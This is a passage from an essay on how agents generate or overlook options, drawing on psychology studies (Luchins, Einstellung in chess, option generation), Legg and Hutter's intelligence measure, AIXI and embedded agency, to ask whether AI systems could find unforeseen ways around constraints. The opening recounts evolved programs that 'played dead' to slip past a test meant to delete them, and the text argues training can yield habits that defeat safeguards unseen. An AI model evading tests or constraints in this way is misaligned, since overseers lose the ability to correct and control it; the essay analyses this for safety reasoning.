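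Ofria changed the test to use the same random mix of inputs as the normal environment. Programs then evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some of them still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and deleting any program that copied itself faster than its ancestors.

The first programs needed no notion of a test or of deception to do what Lehman and colleagues call "playing dead". A mutant that happened to stop on the test inputs survived a check that deleted its faster rivals, and then multiplied.

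These stories show that unplanned variation can defeat a safeguard, but not how often it does. The organisers selected them from 90 submissions, and people were presumably more likely to send in surprising results than dull ones. In many cases the researchers noticed the problem and fixed it. Sims, for instance, gave his creatures time to fall over before measuring their speed.

### How rare behaviour becomes likely

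Suppose that a behaviour has probability p of appearing in any one trial, and that the trials are independent. The probability that it never appears in n trials is (1 − p) multiplied by itself n times. So the probability that it appears at least once is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is one in a million, the results are:

| Number of trials | Chance of at least one appearance |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% |
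| 100,000 | about 9.5% |
| 1,000,000 | about 63% |
| 3,000,000 | about 95% |

Maisy's safe has ten billion possible combinations, so even a million random attempts would give her only about a one in ten thousand chance of opening it.

Rewards for partial success can greatly reduce the number of trials a learner needs to find a strategy. Suppose a strategy has six steps, and random behaviour gets each step right one time in ten. It gets all six right one time in a million, so the first success takes a million trials on average. But if the learner gets a reward for each correct step and keeps the steps it has mastered, each step takes about ten trials and the whole strategy about sixty. Maisy can't find the combination of a well-made safe this way, because the safe gives no sign that her first digit is right.

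Some behaviours can never appear. The network that crashed its opponents could do so only because its designers' encoding of moves allowed very distant ones. If its output had covered only the squares near the centre, no number of games would have produced the winning move. A useful behaviour that does appear can still be lost, since the mutant that has it may die before reproducing.

### A better first premise

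An agent can't deliberately choose an action as a means of escape unless it has thought of it as one. But the argument about AI needs a premise about what agents might carry out, which covers more than what they deliberately choose. A better version is:

*Nothing can select a strategy that no process has generated, but the generating process need not be thought.*

The process might be deliberation, mutation, random exploration or copying somebody else. The agent need not do the selecting either, since natural selection or a training algorithm can do it.

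A strategy produced by training may not be the agent's own choice, which matters if we want to know whether to blame the agent. It matters much less to someone relying on a constraint, because Ofria's safeguard failed even though no program had chosen to defeat it.

The new premise also weakens the connection between unforeseen behaviour and intelligence. A simple system with ten million trials may stumble on a strategy that a brilliant planner with one attempt never thinks of. Unforeseen behaviour therefore isn't always a sign that a system has thought of more than its designers did.

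The robber gets only one attempt at the safe, because a wrong guess traps him. If a million robbers each guessed the five-digit code at random, about ten would open the safe, but any one robber has only a 1 in 100,000 chance. He can't learn from failure, so he has to work out the code in advance or find another plan. He can run through plans in his head, which is a kind of trial and error, but trying a plan this way means he has conceived of it. He is limited by what he can represent and how accurately he can predict the results.

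If a system is planning a single new attempt, it would be reassuring to know that it hasn't thought of a way around a constraint. After long training, this is weaker evidence that the constraint will hold, because the system may have acquired a habit that defeats the constraint without ever representing it. Someone who searches the system's plans for an escape could then find nothing.

However, training can favour such a habit only if the habit earned rewards during training. If designers add a new kind of constraint afterwards, a habit might get around it by luck, but no process has selected the habit for doing so. Training also gives people many chances to see unwanted behaviour and correct it, as Sims did, whereas a planner may make its first attempt without any earlier failures for people to learn from.

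Many AI systems combine the two. A language model may write out a plan during training and receive a reward when the plan works, which makes it more likely to plan that way again. Long training can therefore make the model good at planning, including for situations that never came up in training.

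## Where do options come from in human thinking, and do more intelligent people find more of them?

The woman in the locked room will think of the window only if something brings it to mind. Kalis and colleagues doubt that people have a separate mental process for coming up with options. They think options come from memory, perception and problem-solving, in proportions that depend on the situation. A traveller who has missed a train may remember the coffee bar if the station is familiar, but has to work harder to think of something to do in a strange city.

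They still treat generating options as a distinct part of making a decision. They also distinguish it from creative thinking, since a creative idea has to be new and an option can be something the person does every day. In one of their experiments, people's behaviour and brain activity differed depending on whether they were choosing between options they had come up with themselves or options the experimenters had provided.

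What people want also affects which options they think of. Kalis and colleagues expect that someone with a free afternoon will think of calling a friend if they value company, or of working on a manuscript if they are driven by achievement. Smith would attribute this to the practical imagination. Another group of psychologists has tested the simpler idea that people think of whatever has generally turned out well.

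### How candidates come to mind

Morris, Phillips and colleagues propose in *Generating options and choosing between them rely on distinct forms of value* that people evaluate possible actions in two different ways, for example when deciding what to cook for a vegetarian friend.

1. From years of eating, you have a rough sense of how good each dish usually is. Consulting it takes almost no effort, but it ignores who is coming tonight.
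2. A few dishes with a high general value come to mind. One of them may be steak.
3. You work out how good each of these dishes would be tonight, which takes more effort, and realise that steak would be a disaster.
4. You choose the best of the dishes you thought of.

The chance that you choose a dish is therefore a product of two chances:

P(choose A) = P(A comes to mind) × P(choose A | A comes to mind)

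A dish's general value mainly affects whether it comes to mind, while its value tonight mainly affects whether you then choose it. If a dish has no chance of coming to mind, you won't choose it, however well it would suit your friend.

This saves a lot of time. Morris and colleagues simulated agents that had 1,000 possible actions and 1,025 units of time. Working out how good an action would be in the present case took one unit, and carrying out an action took 25. An agent that examined all 1,000 actions found the best one but had time to act only once. An agent that relied entirely on general value could act 41 times but often chose poor actions. One that examined ten actions each time could act 29 times. The agents that gained the most examined between 2 and 12 actions, except when general value perfectly predicted how good an action would be in the present case, which made further thinking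 pointless.

With this filter, the agent misses some better actions. In the simulation, both kinds of value follow a bell curve. If the correlation between them is 0.5 and an agent examines the ten actions with the highest general value, those ten will include the best of the 1,000 about one time in five. Ten actions picked at random would include it one time in a hundred.

To test whether people think like this, Morris and colleagues needed situations where general value was a bad guide. In their first experiment, 185 people imagined that they had just had dental surgery and had to avoid food that was moist or chewy or had seeds. They had 30 seconds to decide what to cook for dinner. They listed every food that had crossed their minds, including any they had rejected at once. They then rated each food from 1 to 7 for how much they liked it in general and for how well it suited the doctor's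 orders.

| | Above the midpoint | Below the midpoint |
|---|---|---|
| General liking for foods that came to mind | 66% | 13% |
| Suitability of foods that came to mind | 49% | 33% |
| Suitability of foods people chose | 85% | 3% |

A third of the foods that came to mind were poor choices for someone with a sore mouth, but people hardly ever chose one. In a later version with 105 people, how much they liked a food was a better predictor of whether it came to mind than how often they ate it.

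A weakness of these experiments is that nobody can list all the foods that didn't come to mind, so Morris and colleagues ran others with the twelve months of the year. They randomly assigned each month a value from 1 to 12 points, which participants learned by choosing between pairs of months 132 times. Participants then had to name a month whose third letter comes late in the alphabet (the best answer is May). They had been told that the points no longer mattered, but months that had been worth more were still slightly more likely to come to mind. Among the 324 people in the first of these experiments, each extra point raised the odds by about 3%. The points had no detectable effect on which month people chose from those they had thought of.

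The effect is small, and it may not hold for bad experiences. When Morris and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,787 people, they found the effect among those who had won points in the first stage but not among those who had lost points.

People also find the habit hard to reverse. The researchers asked 387 people to name either the dinner they would most want or the one they would least want. The second group was over six times as likely to report thinking of a food they liked as the first group was to report thinking of one they disliked. This may be partly because people like more foods than they dislike. A version using months, with equal numbers of good and bad ones, gave a result in the same direction, though Morris and colleagues call it preliminary.

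If they are right, people are most likely to miss an action that is usually poor but happens to be good now. A window is usually a worse way out of a building than a door, and the woman has left thousands of rooms by the door, so the window may not occur to her. She might still think of it by asking herself what else in the room opens, since people can also search their memories for things with a particular feature, such as foods that need little chewing.

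### Taking the first option

If good options tend to come to mind early, a person in a hurry could take the first one. Johnson and Raab tested this idea on handball players in *Take The First* (2003). As Bennis and Pachur (2011) recount in *Simple Heuristics that Help Us Win*, teenage players watched match scenes that each froze after ten seconds, then said what first came to mind for the attacker with the ball, such as shooting or passing to the left wing. They then had 45 seconds to think of other options before picking the best. Four coaches from professional-level teams rated all the options.

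The coaches judged the first options appropriate more often than the later ones. The players stuck with their first option in about 60% of cases, and they would have done better overall if they had always done so.

Johnson and Raab think the handball players' first option was good because experience had taught them what works in similar situations, so better options came to mind more easily. Someone who has never played handball has no such experience, so it doesn't follow that people are generally better off with fewer options.

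Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, found less support for taking the first option among 92 chess players, most of them below master level. For each of four positions, the players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add others and four minutes to settle on the best. They averaged 2.2 moves per position and settled on their first in only 37% of cases. Their first moves weren't reliably better than their later ones. An earlier study of 34 players, some of them grandmasters, had found that quality fell from the first move to the third, so the first idea may be reliably the best only among highly skilled players.

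Raab and colleagues had also predicted that stronger players would come up with fewer moves, but players with higher ratings in fast online chess came up with more moves in all four positions. Expertise can evidently improve people's first idea without stopping them from thinking of others.

### Missing a solution one could carry out

The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, a box of tacks and a book of matches, and asked them to attach the candle to a vertical surface. They could do this by emptying the box, tacking it to the surface and standing the candle on it. German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, explain that people think of this more slowly, if at all, when the box is full of tacks than when it is empty. They can easily tip out the tacks, so the solution is available in both cases, but seeing the box used as a container makes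 it harder to think of it as a shelf.

Psychologists call this functional fixedness. German and Defeyter found it in six- and seven-year-olds but not in younger children. Seven-year-olds can do most things better than five-year-olds, but they presumably also have firmer ideas about what boxes are for.

A method that has worked before can hide a better one in the same way. In 1942, the psychologist Abraham Luchins asked people to measure out amounts of water using three jars. In an example from Bilalić and McLeod (2014), in *Why Good Thoughts Block Better Ones*, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour off enough to fill the 21-unit jar once and the 3-unit jar twice:

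127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100

Luchins's participants solved five problems with this method, then got problems that they could solve either the same way or more simply. With jars of 23, 49 and 3 units and a target of 20, the old method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3), but so does filling the 23-unit jar and pouring off 3. Over 80% of participants didn't notice the shorter method. When Luchins gave them a problem that only the shorter method would solve, 64% failed, compared with 5% of a group that had skipped the first five problems.

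*Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) tested whether real experts are harder to fool than people who have done only five practice problems. Bilalić and colleagues showed 34 strong chess players a position and asked for the shortest way to win, with no time limit. The position allowed a smothered mate, a famous five-move sequence in which a player sacrifices the queen so that the enemy king ends up trapped behind its own pieces. It also allowed a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Players who missed the shorter win then saw almost the same position, with one bishop moved so that the smothered mate no longer worked. This second position was also given to 24 weaker players who hadn't seen the first.

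| Playing strength | Found the short win with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 100% | not tested |
| International Master | 50% | 100% |
| Master | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Master | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | not tested | 63% |
| Class B | not tested | 13% |
| Class C (average) | not tested | 0% |

All the strong players in the second test could find the three-move win, but most missed it when the position also contained a familiar one. International Masters did about as well with the smothered mate on the board as Class A players did without it, and Masters with it did about as well as Class B players without it. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution lowered these players' performance by about three standard deviations of skill, a gap at which the stronger player hardly ever loses. This figure is rough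 because the groups were small, with only six International Masters. But a 1990 experiment by Pertti Saariluoma also found a large effect. Only 11% of players' solutions were the best available when a familiar one was present, compared with 69% when moving a piece had ruled it out.

All the players saw the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter win. Those who failed to find it searched for about as long as those who succeeded, so they didn't fail for lack of effort. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) reports an experiment that tracked the eye movements of another group of Candidate Masters. These players said they were looking for a shorter win, but their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the smothered mate. Even after the researchers removed the familiar solution, players who had already seen it took an average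 of 78 seconds to find the shorter one, compared with 37 seconds for players who had never seen it.

The two wins even begin with the same move, so what these players missed was a strategy and not any single action.

Predicting what other people will miss is also hard. Bilalić and colleagues showed both wins to 12 experts and asked how many players of each strength would find the shorter one. The experts guessed that 59% of Candidate Masters would, but none did. A solution looks obvious once you know it. Anyone who relies on a constraint faces the opposite problem, because they have to allow for ways round it that they haven't thought of.

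### Do more intelligent people think of more options?

The grandmasters' success shows that great expertise can protect people from getting stuck, at least in their own field. It doesn't show that intelligence can, because a chess rating measures playing skill, which depends on thousands of hours of practice as well as on general ability.

Del Missier, Visentini and Mäntylä (2015), in *Option generation in decision making*, studied general ability more directly. They gave 141 undergraduates six minutes each to come up with ways to solve a city's parking problem, raise money for a children's charity and save energy at home. Some students produced six or seven times as many options as others. The students also took tests of memory, mental control and fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. In the fluid intelligence test, they had to pick the figure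 that completed a pattern.

These tests were poor predictors of how many options a student would produce. Together with a test of resisting tempting wrong answers, they accounted for between 2% and 5% of the differences between students, depending on the problem, and none of these results was statistically significant. A test called alternative uses, in which students listed uses for objects such as a brick, accounted for another 14% to 19% of the differences after the researchers had allowed for all the other tests.

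The pattern reversed when the students had to choose among DVD players by following a given rule. Fluid intelligence helped them choose accurately, while skill at thinking of uses for a brick made almost no difference. This supports Kalis and colleagues' view that generating options is a separate part of making a decision, so someone may be good at comparing options but poor at thinking of them.

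The result for intelligence is uncertain because all the participants were students, who probably differ less in intelligence than people in general, which makes a link harder to detect. The brick test's success is also unsurprising, since both it and the three problems required students to write down as many ideas as they could in a limited time. Some earlier studies had found that intelligence played a part, though they used simpler statistical methods.

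*The Cognitive Underpinnings of Option Generation in Everyday Life Decision-Making* (2018), by Leder and colleagues, gives more reason to expect a connection between intelligence and finding options. They asked 157 people to come up with options for everyday situations and found that people's ability to do this was consistent across situations. Four things predicted this ability: fluency with words, fluency with ideas, working memory (how much a person can hold in mind while using it) and processing speed (how fast they do simple mental tasks). Many intelligence tests measure working memory and processing speed.

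A link with speed would also make sense in the simulation by Morris and colleagues. An agent that examines ten actions each time spends 10 of every 35 units of time on thinking. If it could examine actions ten times as fast, it would spend only 1 unit in every 26 on thinking, so it could examine many more actions before thinking took up as large a share of its time.

But Leder and colleagues measured what each ability predicted after removing what the abilities had in common. Psychologists usually infer general intelligence from this common part, since people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. The study therefore shows which particular skills go with having more options, but not how many more options a person with higher general intelligence would have.

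### More options and better options

Counting options can also be misleading, because a long list may contain nothing useful. Del Missier and colleagues had two raters score each option from 1 to 7 for how well it would solve the problem. Students who came up with more options for raising money or saving energy tended to have a higher-rated best option, with correlations of about 0.3, but there was no such link for the parking problem. For parking and fund-raising, the remaining options on longer lists tended to be rated slightly lower than those on shorter lists.

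The students then picked the option they thought was best. Those who had come up with more options didn't pick significantly better ones. A longer list is more likely to include a very good option, but the person still has to recognise it.

A prisoner's chance of escape depends more on his best idea than on the average quality of his ideas. He may get out even if nineteen of his twenty plans are hopeless, provided he can tell which one is good. But several sensible plans that all involve the door won't help him if the door is secure, so the number of different *kinds* of option matters too. In Del Missier and colleagues' study, the number of kinds people came up with depended on much the same abilities as the total number of options, and fluency of ideas was again the best predictor.

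So differences in intelligence among people are weak evidence that greater intelligence lets an agent think of more of the actions open to it. In the one study here that tested intelligence directly, it had little to do with how many options people produced. That may be because the students varied too little in intelligence for an effect to show. A grandmaster and an average club player differ far more than two undergraduates usually do, and the grandmaster sees things that the club player misses.

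More effort doesn't seem enough to make up the difference. Del Missier and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which people tried to think of places for a penniless friend to live or ways to ease parking problems on a campus. The participants usually thought of some good options but missed other very good ones, even when the researchers gave them plenty of time or paid them for better ideas.

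## Is knowing one's options part of what intelligence means?

Del Missier and colleagues tested students' fluid intelligence with pattern puzzles that supplied the possible answers, so a student who was bad at thinking of options lost no marks for it. This is a gap in the test only if intelligence includes the ability to think of options.

### What psychologists' definitions include

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) collects more than a dozen definitions of intelligence, mostly from psychologists. None of them mentions knowing what one can do, but some would be hard to satisfy without it. W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as the ability to solve new problems, and Robert Sternberg defined it as skill at achieving whatever you want in life. The woman who doesn't think of the window does badly by either definition.

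Other definitions lead to different judgements of the mathematician and the caretaker. V. A. C. Henmon counted "knowledge possessed" as part of intelligence, so the caretaker's knowledge of the building counts in his favour. H. Woodrow defined intelligence as the capacity to acquire capacity, which favours the mathematician if he would learn his way around faster.

Legg and Hutter side with Woodrow. They think solving a hard problem at once reflects experience, while solving it eventually may take hardly any intelligence, since an agent could try a vast number of solutions. In their view, intelligence lies in learning and adapting as quickly as the problem allows.

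Legg and Hutter's definition is that intelligence "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Under this definition, thinking of options counts towards intelligence only to the extent that it helps the agent reach its goals.

### A formula for intelligence

Legg and Hutter turn their definition into mathematics. The agent and its environment take turns to send each other signals. The agent sends an action from a finite list, such as *left*, *right*, *up* and *down*. The environment sends back an observation and a reward, which is a number between 0 and 1. The agent's intelligence is then:

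Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), added up over every environment μ in E

- π is the agent, or more exactly the rule by which it picks its next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and never pay out a total reward of more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
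- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's score, which Legg and Hutter call its universal intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20. Legg and Hutter defend this weighting with Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits. Intelligence tests rely on the same principle. Test-takers are expected to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

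*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to performance in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Whether Occam's razor is used affects how much a missed option lowers an agent's score. With it, failing in one environment lowers the score by at most 2^(−K(μ)). If a building with an overlooked window takes 1,000 bits to describe, missing the window lowers the score by less than 1 divided by 10^300. The agent would presumably miss similar windows in other buildings, but these also have tiny weights.

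The list of actions is fixed before the agent does anything. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. The possible actions are 0, 1 and 2. With fair coins, the player should always guess 1, and an intelligent player would change the guess if they noticed that the coins were biased. A real player might also think of offering to buy the coins, but this isn't on the list, so thinking of it can't affect an agent's score.

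Strategies are different, because the agent has to find them for itself. In another example, the only actions are *up* and *down*, and the environment gives a reward whenever the agent's move differs from its previous one. The best strategy is to alternate. Legg and Hutter describe a simple learner that records how much reward each move has produced after each observation. It can't represent this strategy, and so can't learn it, because its record doesn't include its own previous move. A learner with the same two actions can do both if it also records its last two moves.

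Looking further ahead helps in a similar way. Suppose an agent at the foot of a slide can rest for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for a much larger one. It will rest every time if it considers only the next reward, but it will climb if it considers the next two.

So the formula gives credit for finding good strategies but takes knowledge of the elementary actions for granted.

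### An agent that overlooks nothing

The highest-scoring agent possible is called AIXI. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) builds up to it in stages. Hutter first supposes that an agent knows exactly how its environment works and will live for a fixed number of turns. If the agent has finitely many possible actions and perceptions, it has finitely many ways to behave, and it can find the best one by analysing them all in advance. Hutter says this is unremarkable because knowing the environment completely makes the problem trivial.

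AIXI doesn't know its environment. It considers every program that could have produced what it has perceived so far, giving shorter programs more weight. Under each program, it works out what would follow from each action it could take now, each action it could take next, and so on to the end of its life. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the equation, which in slightly simplified notation is:

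aₖ = argmax(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

Here a, o and r stand for actions, observations and rewards, k is the present turn, and m is the last turn. The final sum covers every program q that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions, and ℓ(q) is the program's length in bits. The other sums cover everything AIXI might perceive. Each "max" picks the best action at a later turn, and "argmax" picks the best action now.

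Each of these steps goes through the whole list of actions, so AIXI can't overlook any plan made up of those actions. It may be uncertain what *up* will do, but it is always aware of *up* and of every plan that includes it.

*On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves by contradiction that no computer could run AIXI. AIXI learns to predict any computable environment in which it acts. If AIXI were computable, there could be a computable environment that simulated AIXI's next prediction and then did something else. AIXI would never learn to predict that environment, which is a contradiction.

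AIXI is still useful as a theoretical standard. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes the AIXI framework as today's best understanding of machine intelligence in the limit, but notes that more realistic versions remain impractical.

### What a limit on thinking leaves out

Hutter also designed a version that a computer could run in principle, called AIXI-tl. It considers only programs up to l bits long that take no more than time t to choose each action. *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence* sets out the procedure:

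1. List every possible proof up to a certain length.
2. Keep the programs for which one of these proofs shows that the program never overrates its own prospects.
3. Discard any program that is longer than l bits, and stop any that takes longer than t.
4. On each turn, run the remaining programs. Each proposes an action and estimates the reward it can achieve.
5. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate.

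The procedure requires proofs because a program could otherwise be selected just for predicting an enormous reward. It does not assess whether reward is worth having.

AIXI-tl can still take any action on its list, but it can't follow every strategy. It misses a strategy if the shortest program for it is even one bit over the length limit, if the program is too slow, or if no short proof shows that the program doesn't overestimate its expected reward. *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl* (2018) proposes an agent with no fixed limit on program length. A computable agent therefore doesn't need that limit, although "computable" means only that the calculation eventually finishes.

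Hutter estimates that AIXI-tl's computing time is around t × 2^l, so each extra bit of allowed program length doubles it. If programs can be up to 100 bits long, about as much information as a dozen typed characters, there are roughly 10^30 of them to run. Even at a billion programs a second, AIXI-tl would need about 40 trillion years to choose one action.

Much simpler problems also become too large to search exhaustively. Suppose an agent has ten possible moves at each step and wants to plan twenty steps ahead, which gives it 10^20 sequences to check. At a billion a second, this takes 10^11 seconds, or about 3,200 years. A machine a thousand times faster could plan only three more steps in the same time.

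An agent may know every key on a keyboard without knowing which program is worth typing. With 50 keys, there are about 10^170 ways to type 100 characters. The agent could type any of them, and could copy the right one in a minute if someone showed it the text.

There are even more strategies than sequences, because a strategy can depend on what happens along the way. Suppose the agent with ten moves also sees a red or green light after each one. A complete strategy has to cover 1,048,575 situations over twenty steps, so there are 10^1,048,575 strategies. The agent can avoid comparing them all by working backwards, finding the best last move in each situation, then the best move before that, and so on. This still leaves about 10^26 combinations of moves and lights to check, which would take over three billion years.

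For any agent that someone could build, conceiving of a strategy is therefore a kind of search, and the agent can examine only a tiny fraction of the possible strategies. Part of being intelligent is searching well, as when a grandmaster finds a win that a club player misses. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't measure this directly, because it doesn't limit how much an agent computes between turns. An agent that thinks for a second gets the same score as one that makes the same moves after thinking for a century. The quality of the search affects the score only when the agent has limited time or computing power.

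### "Could" as the result of a search

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Possibility and Could-ness*, uses search to explain the word "could". A simple planning program starts from the present situation and labels as reachable every situation that one of its actions would lead to, then every situation it can reach from those, and so on. If its actions include driving from San Jose to San Francisco and from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley as reachable from San Jose. Once it labels the goal as reachable, it has a plan. Yudkowsky thinks people have a similar procedure built in, and that the feeling that you could do something is what it is like to have found a chain of actions that leads to it.

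His main interest is free will. He argues that a man can truly say "I could jump off that cliff" even if the way his brain works makes it certain he will never choose to.

The account also explains why two people may disagree about what somebody could do. The woman in the locked room would say she couldn't get out, because her search hasn't reached the garden, but a passer-by who has noticed the window would say she could.

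The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected in a comment on the post that people regard many things as possible that their minds would never list, such as jumping off a cliff in a clown suit. If "possible" means whatever an agent's search goes through, then what is possible depends on how efficient the search is. Aaronson asked whether a slower algorithm that works through more cases really has more choices. He suggested talking about the space being searched instead.

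Aaronson is right about open actions, since the window was a way out before anyone looked for one. But Yudkowsky's account works well for conceived actions, which depend on the agent's search.

The objection also shows why counting the possibilities an agent considers is a poor way to measure its intelligence. In one of Yudkowsky's own examples, you have three boards, each with one square missing and 24 left, and have to cover any one of them with 12 dominoes. If you colour the squares in two alternating colours, each domino has to cover one square of each colour, so a board can be covered only if it has equal numbers of both. Only the third board does, so you can rule out the other two. Someone who sees this considers far fewer arrangements than someone who doesn't, and solves the problem sooner.

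A better statement of the second premise would therefore be that greater intelligence helps an agent find more of the *useful* actions open to it. The agent may find them by considering fewer actions in total.

### Why an agent needs "could" at all

Yudkowsky's planner needs a starting point, so it treats its basic actions as reachable without any search. For example, you can throw a rock, and the rock would break the window, so you can break the window. But the account doesn't explain how throwing a rock came to be one of the basic actions.

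Anna Salamon, in *Decision theory: An outline of some upcoming posts* (2009), asks why anyone would design an agent that thinks in terms of "could" and "should". If designers had unlimited computing power, they could work out the best response to every possible input in advance and build it in. The agent would never need to compare alternatives. With limited computing power, it is better to let the agent do some of this work when it has to act. An agent playing chess knows which move it has to answer, so it can concentrate on that position and ignore the others that might have arisen.

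Salamon's argument assumes that the agent affects the world only through its outputs and the outputs it would have given to other inputs. That assumption fails if, for instance, the heat from the agent's processor matters as much as its chosen actions, because the agent is then doing something, warming the room, that isn't on its list of options.

Salamon also assumes that agents have finite lists of inputs and outputs, but points out a case where this can't be right. Suppose you and I must each cooperate or defect, and each of us can see the other's policy, meaning the rule the other uses to decide. If you have three possible policies, I can respond to each by cooperating or defecting, which gives me eight policies. But if you can also cooperate or defect in response to each of my eight, you should have 256. Each of us needs more policies than the other, so our lists can't both be finite.

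### Agents without a list of actions

Demski and Garrabrant explain the more general problem with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game, which he can affect only by pressing buttons on the controller, and he is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, so she can't hold an exact model of it in her head. She is also made of the same stuff as the world, so it can change her too.

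AIXI is a theory of agents like Alexei. It chooses the best action from a set, which for Alexei is the buttons. Emmy has no such set, because nothing marks exactly where she ends and the world begins.

A robot's designers can know every command they can send to its motors and still not foresee everything it could do, so a robot may be less like Alexei than it seems. The robot could use a stick to press a switch that was out of reach. This takes only commands already on the list, so the designers have overlooked a strategy. The robot could also fit itself with a second arm, which would add new commands to the list. Or its weight could crack the floor, which perhaps no command describes.

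According to Demski and Garrabrant, an agent larger than its environment can think through the consequences of every possible course of action, but an agent like Emmy can't, at least not straightforwardly. They raise a related difficulty for updateless decision theory, under which an agent does whatever its earlier self would have committed it to doing. The theory works only if the earlier self could foresee every situation. A realistic agent has to be able to think of new possibilities, so its earlier self can't have settled everything.

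An agent that reasons about itself can go wrong even with a complete list of its options. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It knows its own program and looks for proofs about what it would get in each case. If it finds a proof that $5 would leave it better off, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10. Given enough time, it finds a proof that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing, so it takes the $5. The proof is valid because the agent doesn't take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. The agent has thought of the better option but dismissed it.

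AIXI has a different limitation. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, AIXI considers only computable environments, but it isn't computable itself. If its surroundings contain another AIXI, it can't consider the true environment. It also can't represent itself as part of the environment. If pressing *down* would cut its power, AIXI would have *down* on its list of actions but couldn't represent pressing it as switching itself off. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, try to state such failures precisely and prove that they occur, focusing on one variant of AIXI. *From AGI to ASI* reports that a recent extension of the theory addresses both problems by letting the agent consider environments that contain other agents like itself.

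### Awareness as a matter of degree

AIXI is aware of every course of action because its definition gives it a complete list of actions and unlimited computing power. Every other agent is aware of only some. Two agents can't always be ranked by how aware they are. For example, one prisoner may think of escaping through the window and miss a loose floorboard, while another does the reverse.

A higher score on Legg and Hutter's formula also doesn't guarantee that an agent will think of everything a lower-scoring one does. They argue that Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score lower than their simple learner because it can only play chess. But Deep Blue finds winning chess strategies that the simple learner never would.

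A very high score means that an agent does well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones, so assuming the agent will keep overlooking good strategies would be rash. But the score is almost no evidence of how the agent would do in any one complex environment, such as a particular prison, because each contributes so little to it.

The score can't be calculated exactly, because no program can work out the complexity of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, point out that this makes it hard to build a practical test from the definition. A real test can use only a limited sample of tasks, and the choice of tasks affects what one can conclude from the result about finding options.

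## Can an agent that suspects it is missing options find them?

The woman in the locked room may never think of the window but still suspect there is a way out she hasn't thought of. That suspicion gives her a reason to keep looking, but no idea where to look. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have built formal models of agents in her position.

### Unawareness and zero probability

If someone hasn't thought of a possibility, it may seem harmless to say that she gives it a probability of zero, since either way she does nothing to prepare for it. Schipper (2009), in *Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility*, describes a choice that separates the two. Someone is buying a firm that may face a costly lawsuit, and she can sign one of three contracts that are otherwise identical:

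- **Contract 1:** the buyer is responsible for the lawsuit.
- **Contract 2:** the seller is responsible for it.
- **Contract 3:** the seller is responsible for it, but the buyer pays the seller a bonus if there is no lawsuit.

A buyer who is certain that there will be no lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 1 and 2 but avoids contract 3, because she expects to owe the bonus. A buyer who is certain that there will be a lawsuit is indifferent between contracts 2 and 3 but avoids contract 1. A third buyer, who skimmed the documents and never thought about a lawsuit, is indifferent between all three. No probability can produce that pattern, because the chances of a lawsuit and of no lawsuit add up to one and so can't both be zero. But the third buyer disregards both possibilities, since someone who hasn't thought about a lawsuit hasn't thought about the absence of one either.

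This test would be hard to run on real people. Asking people to rank bets on an event makes them aware of it, as *A Note on Unawareness and Zero Probability* (Li, 2008) points out.

Li also gives an example in which unawareness removes an option. Charlie is deciding whether to walk in the park. If he hasn't thought of rain, taking a walk with an umbrella won't occur to him, though it may be the option he would like most if he did think of rain. If he had thought of rain but given it zero probability, he could still have considered taking the umbrella and decided not to.

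Someone who suspects she is missing options has a reason to avoid committing herself. Li compares her with a person who expects to be weak-willed tomorrow and may want to limit his later choices today. She expects to know more tomorrow, so she would rather leave herself free to change her mind.

### Why the standard model has no room for unawareness

Economists usually represent knowledge with a set of states, written Ω. Each state is a complete description of one way the world might be. An event E is the set of states in which something is true, such as "the window opens". The other symbols are:

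- K(E): the states in which the agent knows E.
- U(E): the states in which the agent is unaware of E.
- ¬E: all the states outside E.
- A ⊆ B: every state in A is also in B.
- ∅: the empty set, which contains no states.

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, propose three conditions that any sensible notion of unawareness should meet:

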